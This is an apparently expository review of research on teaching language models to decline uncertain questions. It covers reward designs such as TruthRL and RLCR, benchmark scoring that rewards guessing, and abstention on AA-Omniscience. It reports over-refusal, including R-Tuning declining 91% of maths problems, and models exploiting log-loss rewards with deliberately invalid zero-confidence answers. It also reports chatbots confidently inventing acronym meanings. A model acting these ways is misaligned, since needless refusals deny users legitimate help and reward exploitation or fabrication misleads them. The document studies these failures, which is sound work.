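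In Wei and colleagues' closed-book tests, R-Tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3% of questions, but it also lowered correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. The loss was much larger in an unrelated subject, school mathematics, where the original model solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems, while the tuned model solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) still studied R-Tuning as one of two refusal methods because it was widely used.

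### How the reward changes the best strategy

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores answers that the current model has just generated. What the model learns then depends on the reward. Let p be the probability that its answer is correct:

| Reward | Expected reward for answering | Reward for declining | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | p | 0 | Always answer |
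| 1 if right, 0 for declining, −1 if wrong | 2p − 1 | 0 | Answer if p is above 0.5 |
| 1 if right, minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness | p², if the stated confidence is p | No separate option | Give the likeliest answer and report p |

The first two rows use the scoring rule from the previous section, with a penalty for each error of zero in the first row and one point in the second. Wei and colleagues call training with the one-point penalty TruthRL.

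TruthRL uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Each response receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong date, a right-or-wrong reward gives them the same score, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward gives them scores of 0 and −1, which produce advantages of +1 and −1. If the group also contains several correct answers, the average rises above zero and "I don't know" gets a negative advantage. Training therefore encourages "I don't know" only while wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and that balance changes as the model learns.

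Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: wrong | Closed-book: declined | With retrieval: correct | With retrieval: wrong | With retrieval: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
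| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With retrieval, the three-way reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 percentage points compared with the right-or-wrong reward, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by about 8 points. That tradeoff is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good. Without retrieval, 40% of the answers the model still gave were wrong, so it would be a poor source for facts such as birthdays.

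On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model declined to answer 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. The models trained on correct answers or with the right-or-wrong reward were wrong on nearly all of these questions. The method also helped larger models, but to a lesser extent. For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for declining. With the higher reward, the model declined 33.7% of CRAG questions, compared with 24.0% under the zero reward, and wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%. They conclude that zero is the best value, but they scored the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which, like the zero reward, gives no points for a refusal. If a refusal is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher (51.6 against 49.2). The best reward therefore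 depends on how much harm errors and refusals cause.

The program that grades the answers matters at least as much. When Wei and colleagues used simple rules instead of a language model to judge correctness, wrong answers fell to 3.6% of questions, but correct answers fell to zero because the model declined nearly every question. This is probably because rigid rules reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so almost any answer is likely to score worse than declining.

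TruthRL also provides some evidence that stale labels do harm. In one variant, Wei and colleagues kept the three-way reward but rewarded refusals on questions that labels fixed before training marked as unknown. The share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 25.6 to 23.2 percentage points, and the researchers attribute this to labels that no longer matched the model's knowledge.

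### Rewarding accurate confidence

TruthRL teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above 50%. It doesn't teach it to tell 55% from 95%, which a user with a stricter threshold needs. Damani and colleagues therefore have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

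where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which is higher for more reliable answers, so the model doesn't have to give up accuracy to be calibrated.

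Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a composer's birthday. It scores 0.36 on average if it reports a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it reports certainty. If it guesses the organist's birthday at random, it scores almost zero on average by reporting its actual 1/365 chance of being right, and nearly −1 by reporting 0.99.

The derivation depends on the squared gap. Log-loss also favours honest confidence, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer the best choice. With log-loss in place of the squared gap, an honest answer earns

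p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, earns exactly zero. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in an artificial task in which a model had to predict the next of five outcomes. The model trained with log-loss gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the one trained with the squared gap was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the log-loss version didn't collapse and was only slightly less accurate.

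Rewarding calibration alone was even worse. The model trained this way gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, much like the model Kalai and colleagues described that is always wrong but perfectly calibrated.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer it. A RAG system faces a similar situation when its search misses a page it needs. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its doubts in writing and rated its confidence as a number.

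| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for declining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
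| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But the ordinary model's token probabilities were slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and poor calibration can often be corrected afterwards. The results on the other question sets are more impressive because RLCR was the best at separating correct from incorrect answers, by a clear margin. Its calibration error on those sets was still large, at 0.21.

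An RLCR model always answers, so it still needs a confidence threshold below which its answers are withheld. Without one, it was wrong on 37.9% of the HotpotQA questions, about the same as the ordinary model.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A doctor may want a model to answer only when it is more than 95% confident, while someone preparing for a pub quiz may accept 30%. Kalai and colleagues suggested including the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so Wu, Liu and colleagues tried training a model to adapt to it. They gave each training problem a random confidence threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and penalised wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points.

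This failed. The trained Qwen3-4B declined to answer about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave, and it declined too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

In their second attempt, they left the threshold out of the prompt. The model states a confidence q, and a program later hides the answer if q is below the user's threshold t. For training, they assumed that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a hidden one 2t − 1, so showing the answer has the higher expected score exactly when its probability of being right, p, is above t. Averaged over all users, a right answer with confidence q scores 2q − q² and a wrong one scores −q².

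These are the same amounts as in RLCR. A model that maximises Damani and colleagues' reward therefore also does the best it can for users whose thresholds are spread evenly across all possible values.

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Its AUROC was 0.902, a large gain over both the 0.715 it had before training and the 0.786 of a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Its calibration error was 0.18. It solved 39.5% of the problems, compared with 36.1% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but a difference that small means little with only 100 problems.

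They also found a simpler way to estimate confidence, which required no change to the reward. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. The critic's prediction at the last token of an answer had an AUROC of 0.881 and a calibration error of only 0.06.

### Training the model or training a checker

The critic's success suggests that it may be possible to leave the answering model unchanged and train something else to judge its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. A correct answer scored 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ and declining scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score only when the chance of being right was above τ.

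For the first approach, they trained each of four variants of the model three times with reinforcement learning. For the second, the original model generated four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and they trained a separate copy, the selector, to predict which answers were correct. They also tested the original model's P(True) score. They calibrated the selector and P(True) on another 500 TriviaQA questions, then tested everything at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. They used NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, to test transfer.

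| System | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of answers given | TriviaQA: points per question | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, of answers given | NQ-Open: points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
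| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always declining | 0% | none given | 0 | 0% | none given | 0 |

In all three training runs, the selector answered more TriviaQA questions than P(True) and made fewer errors. At the stricter threshold, P(True) accepted only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector answered about a fifth of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong. Training the three selectors took 1.9 hours in total, and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours.

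The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show which variant was better. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points. Coverage fell by about as much even when the training reward did not depend on the threshold.

Terven and colleagues suggest a possible reason. If all the sampled responses in a group are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and comparing rewards within the group cancels this out, so the threshold matters only in groups that mix answers and refusals. The same problem may have affected Wu, Liu and colleagues' first attempt. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the penalty when a group contains only right and wrong answers.

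This comparison is not a fair test of checkers against reinforcement learning in general. Each run used only 504 questions, and an answer had to match a listed one exactly to be marked correct. A similarly rigid rule ruined one of Wei and colleagues' models. Terven and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand, which they had not chosen to be representative, and found that 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were correct. Correcting those marks barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

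### New subjects, long answers and later versions

On NQ-Open, every system in the table, including the selector, did worse than one that always declines to answer. The selector ranked answers better than P(True) did (AUROC 0.787 against 0.648), but it was calibrated on TriviaQA, and that calibration did not fit NQ-Open. Kamath and colleagues found the same problem in BERT.

TruthRL's training transferred better. After training on CRAG alone, the model gave fewer wrong answers on all three other factual benchmarks. On GSM8K, it solved 84.6% of the problems, up from 83.0%, and declined to answer only 2.7%, so it avoided R-Tuning's mass refusals.

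Wu, Liu and colleagues make the boldest claim about transfer, that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. They tested their mathematics model, which has four billion weights, on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts that a model of that size mostly doesn't know. Training raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 and cut its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The higher AUROC supports their claim to some extent. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 implies an average confidence of roughly 50%. Even if it had abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.5, it would still have given a wrong answer to at least 40% of the questions.

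The critic's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.734, slightly higher than that of the stated confidence, but its calibration error was 0.67. A critic's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones can therefore carry over to a new subject even when its confidence estimates become badly wrong.

Long answers need a confidence for each claim, but marking every claim by hand is expensive. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. They combined these confidences into one by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. When they are multiplied, ten steps at 0.8 each give an overall confidence of 0.11, which may be appropriate for a wrong solution but doesn't show which step is doubtful. When the lowest is used, the overall confidence can be 0.11 only if the model gives at least one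 step that confidence.

AUROC for single steps rose from 0.617 to 0.788 with the lowest-number method and to 0.741 with multiplication. GPT-5 judged which steps were correct. These results are encouraging, but steps in a proof depend on each other and lead to an answer that a program can check. A biography of the organist has no final answer to learn from, and an error in her birthday doesn't make the name of her church less likely to be right.

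There is less reason to expect the skill to survive in later versions of a model, since confidence trained with EliCal lost much of its ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers after Fu and colleagues updated the model. A developer who updates a model trained with RLCR or TruthRL may therefore have to repeat the training.

### Doubt in words only

A model can also learn to write about doubt without becoming better at recognising its errors, as Chen and colleagues' Classical Chinese model did when it copied the modest phrases of court officials. In a more recent example, Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a model on mathematics, but the model's written analyses of its doubts remained generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution.

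To improve the analyses, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. AUROC on mathematics then rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because the model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

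A further comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of writing out doubts. When the researchers told the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyse its doubts before giving a confidence number, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and the written analysis added a little.

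The confidence scores from RLCR were somewhat meaningful. They covered the whole range from low to high, and they usually stayed close together when the model analysed the same answer several times. On unfamiliar subjects, however, the model was often highly confident in contradictory answers. If it answers a question with 12 March at 0.7 confidence and, in another sample, with 4 June at 0.6, at least one score is too high, because the two add up to more than 1.

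## How tests reward guessing, and how current models behave when they may decline

Most well-known tests give a model no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. Training a model to decline when it is unsure therefore tends to lower its test scores. Even so, some models released in 2026 decline most of the questions they can't answer, while others that answer more questions correctly still guess on most of the rest.

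### Why guessing wins

When a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal, any guess is worth making, as the threshold formula implies. Kalai and colleagues prove this for every test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If the correct answer is one of a limited number of possibilities, the model must assign at least one of them a probability above zero, and choosing that answer scores more than zero on average.

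A model that guesses 1,000 people's birthdays at random will get about three right and 997 wrong. On a test that gives points only for correct answers, it will still score higher than a model that declines all 1,000 questions.

Chatbots do guess in this way. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of declining. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

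The proof matters for real models only if developers care about the scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, because developers use test results to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. A method that reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy is then hard to adopt. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't measure how strongly scores influence these choices. There is better evidence for the effect of using such a score in training. When Wei and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B only for correct answers, it stopped declining closed-book questions altogether.

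### How ten tests score a refusal

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without that option. On SWE-bench, where models try to fix bugs in real software, admitting uncertainty scores the same as submitting a fix that doesn't work. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, also reports calibration error, but its main score is accuracy.

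The tenth test, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A partly invented answer can therefore score higher than an honest refusal. Language models that grade answers also sometimes mark long, incorrect ones as correct, even in mathematics, which further rewards guessing.

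Ten tests are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some other tests accept a refusal. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But BBQ appears on a separate safety leaderboard, not on the main ones in the survey.

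### Two small models on SimpleQA

The SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini from the first section uses figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document that reports its safety tests of the model. Kalai and colleagues later ran the same two small models again. They also ran them with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. (They call gpt-5-thinking-mini "GPT-5-mini".)

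| Test run | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| System card | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Kalai and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Kalai and colleagues | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| The same, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| The same, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

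o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini in both ordinary comparisons, but it gives about three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary comparisons was therefore due to declining to answer, not to having less knowledge.

The last rows also show how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. Guessing added answers to about 62% of the questions but raised accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so declining those questions was sensible.

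When GPT-5-mini was not told to guess, 57% of the answers it gave were wrong, so it should have declined many more questions. A user who asked it about an obscure person would get a refusal more often than not, but would still have little reason to trust any answer it gave.

GPT-5-mini's rate of declining differed by 11 percentage points between the two ordinary runs, even though the test was the same. Different settings are the most likely reason. Small differences in abstention between a developer's report and an independent test therefore mean little.

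### Stating the penalty in the question

A penalty for wrong answers removes the advantage of guessing, but how large it should be depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with a penalty of any size.

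Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the question itself states how the test scores errors and refusals. The rubric can offer a reward for declining instead of a penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives

correct: 1, declined: 0, wrong: −t/(1 − t)

Giving 75% credit for declining is equivalent to a penalty of three points per error. They chose the reward version because it makes it easier to see that a model should answer if it is more than 75% sure.

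To test the idea, they asked whether a developer would want to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it declines. In February 2026, they applied this method to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and the models' default settings.

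Kalai and colleagues asked every question first without a rubric, then with rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The table, based on their results for the two lowest penalties, shows the average points per question with and without the check.

| Model | No penalty, not stated | No penalty, stated | One-point penalty, not stated | One-point penalty, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
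| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the check also reduced errors. With a one-point penalty, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. Without a rubric, that share fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Opus 4.5.

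Once the question included the rubric, the check raised every score. At zero penalty, however, declining was pointless, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points in that column therefore comes from better guessing and doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

With a one-point penalty for errors, the check also raised scores when the question didn't state the penalty. Penalising errors is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile. An open rubric also lets the same model guess on one test and decline on another, so a developer doesn't have to choose one behaviour for every test.

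Stating the penalty also helped without the check, most of all with Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Grok 4 could evidently recognise some of its doubtful answers but gave them anyway unless the question stated the penalty for an error. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check alone helped more than the stated penalty alone.

When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rubric. Declining every question would have scored higher. With the three-point penalty, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but each model got more than a quarter of its answers wrong. With the nine-point penalty, the threshold was 90%, and each model got more than a tenth wrong.

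In all cases but one, the models declined more often as the rubric's threshold rose, though still not often enough. The Qwen3-14B variants that Terven and colleagues trained, by contrast, hardly changed their behaviour.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to be careful only when it sees a scoring rule, and still guess when someone asks for the organist's birthday. The researchers suggest that tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model can infer how much harm an error would do, though test designers would first have to agree on those harms. Sorting answers into correct, wrong and declined also leaves no place for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 12 March".

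The experiment used only short factual questions and one way of reducing hallucination. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, whose GPT-5-mini fares better against o4-mini under the scoring they propose. Their affiliation doesn't affect the proof, but it's a reason to look at other people's measurements.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A language-model agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources, and models must answer them closed-book.

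The main score runs from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. These values are the same as in TruthRL's three-way reward, so answering has a higher expected score than declining when the model's confidence is above 50%.

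Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

A hallucination rate of 70% means that, of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it answered 70% wrongly instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer. The name is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false.

In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone. The company keeps some questions private, and the 86 models tested at the relaunch scored almost the same on those as on the public ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests that models haven't gained much from seeing the public questions in training.

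In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how Fable 5.1 and Carbon handled 1,000 questions. Fable answered 22% of all questions wrongly, which is its accuracy minus its net score. Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score and hallucination rate.

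| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 585 |
| Wrong | 220 | 45 |
| Declined or partly correct | 100 | 370 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 has a higher accuracy than Carbon but also a higher hallucination rate, because it usually guesses when it lacks the answer. If a correct answer earns one point, Carbon is the better choice whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.54 points. A lawyer checking a date of birth would probably prefer Carbon, though someone preparing for a pub quiz might still prefer Fable.

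Argon's error rate is even lower, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three. To score that low with so few wrong answers, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined, or only partly answered, about half or more.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 200 of the 400 questions it did not answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 100 of the questions it declined, it has 700 correct answers, 200 wrong ones and 100 refusals. Its rate rises to 67%, although it makes no more errors. It is therefore useful to look at the share of all questions answered wrongly alongside the rate.

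### A small reward for declining

AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests averaged in Artificial Analysis' headline ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

Even a 5% weight on the hallucination rate is enough to discourage guessing on this test. Before it learns anything new, the model in the example above earns 6 points of the index for its 60% accuracy and 2.5 for its 50% hallucination rate, a total of 8.5. If it guesses on 100 of the questions it would have declined and gets half of them right, its accuracy rises to 65%, which earns 6.5 points, but its hallucination rate rises to 71%, which earns about 1.4. Its total falls to 7.9.

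The same index gives 10% of its weight to a version of Humanity's Last Exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. To get the highest total, a model should therefore decline when unsure on one set of factual questions and guess on the other. The index improves on the leaderboards of 2025, but it still falls some way short of Kalai and colleagues' proposal to change how the main tests are scored.

### Does abstention improve with capability?

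When the test began in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of only 4.8, and just three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates. The most accurate model and the one with the lowest rate have continued to be different ones:

| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
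|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| Autumn 2026 (new version) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The April figures come from Artificial Analysis, and the August ones from its *AA-Omniscience*. The ranking covers dozens of models, and different ones lead on different measures. The August leader, MiniCPM5-1B, is a very small model, with about one billion weights. It can answer few of the questions correctly, but it almost never gives a wrong answer. That fits OpenAI's argument that a model doesn't need to be large to identify the questions it can't answer, though a model can also reach a rate of 1% by declining nearly every question.

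Anthropic's models differ widely too. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis gave Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, a hallucination rate of 25%. The much more accurate Fable 5 had a net score of 43, which implies that it got 22% of all questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 63%. Part of this difference may arise because Fable 5 knew the answers to questions that a smaller model would decline. But the more knowledgeable model clearly didn't decline more readily when it lacked an answer.

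More knowledge still reduces hallucination because it leaves fewer questions for a model to guess at. The best net score on the original questions rose from 4.8 to 43 in about nine months, and most of Fable 5's score came from its accuracy. Fable 5 would still have scored 30 if it had given a wrong answer to every question it declined or answered only partly. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon, which was tested on the new version, would have scored only 17 instead of 54. The other 37 points came from declining questions or answering them partly rather than wrongly.

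Developers' own reports also suggest that abstention depends on what a developer trains for. According to OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains far more often than o4-mini but is no more accurate. Google, by contrast, used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3, although Kalai and colleagues note that the test's designers had not intended this use. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models and declined only about 1% of the questions.

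Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions on AA-Omniscience. The two tests contain different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but such a large difference probably reflects a change in how Google trains its models. The new model shows that a model can be highly accurate and still abstain often, although greater accuracy alone doesn't make models abstain more.

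## Combining a knowledge store with an uncertainty estimate

A system with a knowledge store can search for the organist's birthday instead of declining to answer. It can use its uncertainty to decide whether to search, and the passages it finds to decide whether to answer. Researchers have measured gains from both, mostly of a few percentage points. But retrieved text can raise a model's confidence in wrong answers, which makes the uncertainty estimate less effective at catching them.

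### Letting uncertainty decide whether to search

Searching takes time, and an unhelpful passage can lead the model to give a wrong answer when it already knew the right one. Several systems therefore search only when the model seems unsure. FLARE (2023) has the model draft its next sentence. It searches if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, and it builds the query from the draft (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). If the draft gives the organist's birthday as "4 June", a low probability for "4" would trigger a search. Self-RAG trains the model to write special tokens that request a search and assess the passages. Adaptive-RAG has a separate classifier estimate how complex a question is, then searches not at all, once or repeatedly.

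Researchers usually compare such methods with a system that always retrieves five or more passages. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) use stronger baselines in *Know Before You Fetch*. A Qwen3 model first answers closed-book, and its average token probability serves as its confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system keeps this answer. Otherwise, the model reads one or five passages and answers again. The baselines ignore confidence and retrieve either the same number of passages for every question or a random number, subject to the same limit on the average number retrieved.

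The researchers used two kinds of store, a small pool of passages supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer, and an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows results with a limit of two passages per question on average. The last two columns give the accuracy gain over the best competing policy, in percentage points.

| Questions, model and store | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with five passages | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Gain, same passage limit | Gain, same time |
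|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
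| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% | +3.5 | +3.2 |

The two middle columns largely explain the gains. If the system can choose only between no passages and five, and has no passage limit, even a perfect choice for every question beats the better fixed policy by exactly

min(share of answers corrected, share of answers spoiled)

With the TriviaQA pool, that is only 3.7 points, because retrieval makes so few correct answers wrong that always searching is a nearly perfect policy. With Wikipedia, it is 13.2 points for the smaller model.

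Confidence was most useful when searches were limited. With a limit of half a passage per question, using confidence to direct searches to the questions that needed them most raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 points in every setting. Confidence was a poor guide to how much to read. When low confidence was used to distinguish answers that a first passage would correct from those it would make wrong, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74, but for the step from one passage to five, it was only 0.44 to 0.58.

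The closed-book answer also takes time, about 107 milliseconds for the smaller model on TriviaQA, compared with 132 to 146 for searching and answering from one passage. A system that starts with a closed-book answer therefore saves time only if it skips the search for most questions. The gain for the larger model on Natural Questions is doubtful, since it shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6 when Dong and colleagues required an exact match with the expected answer.

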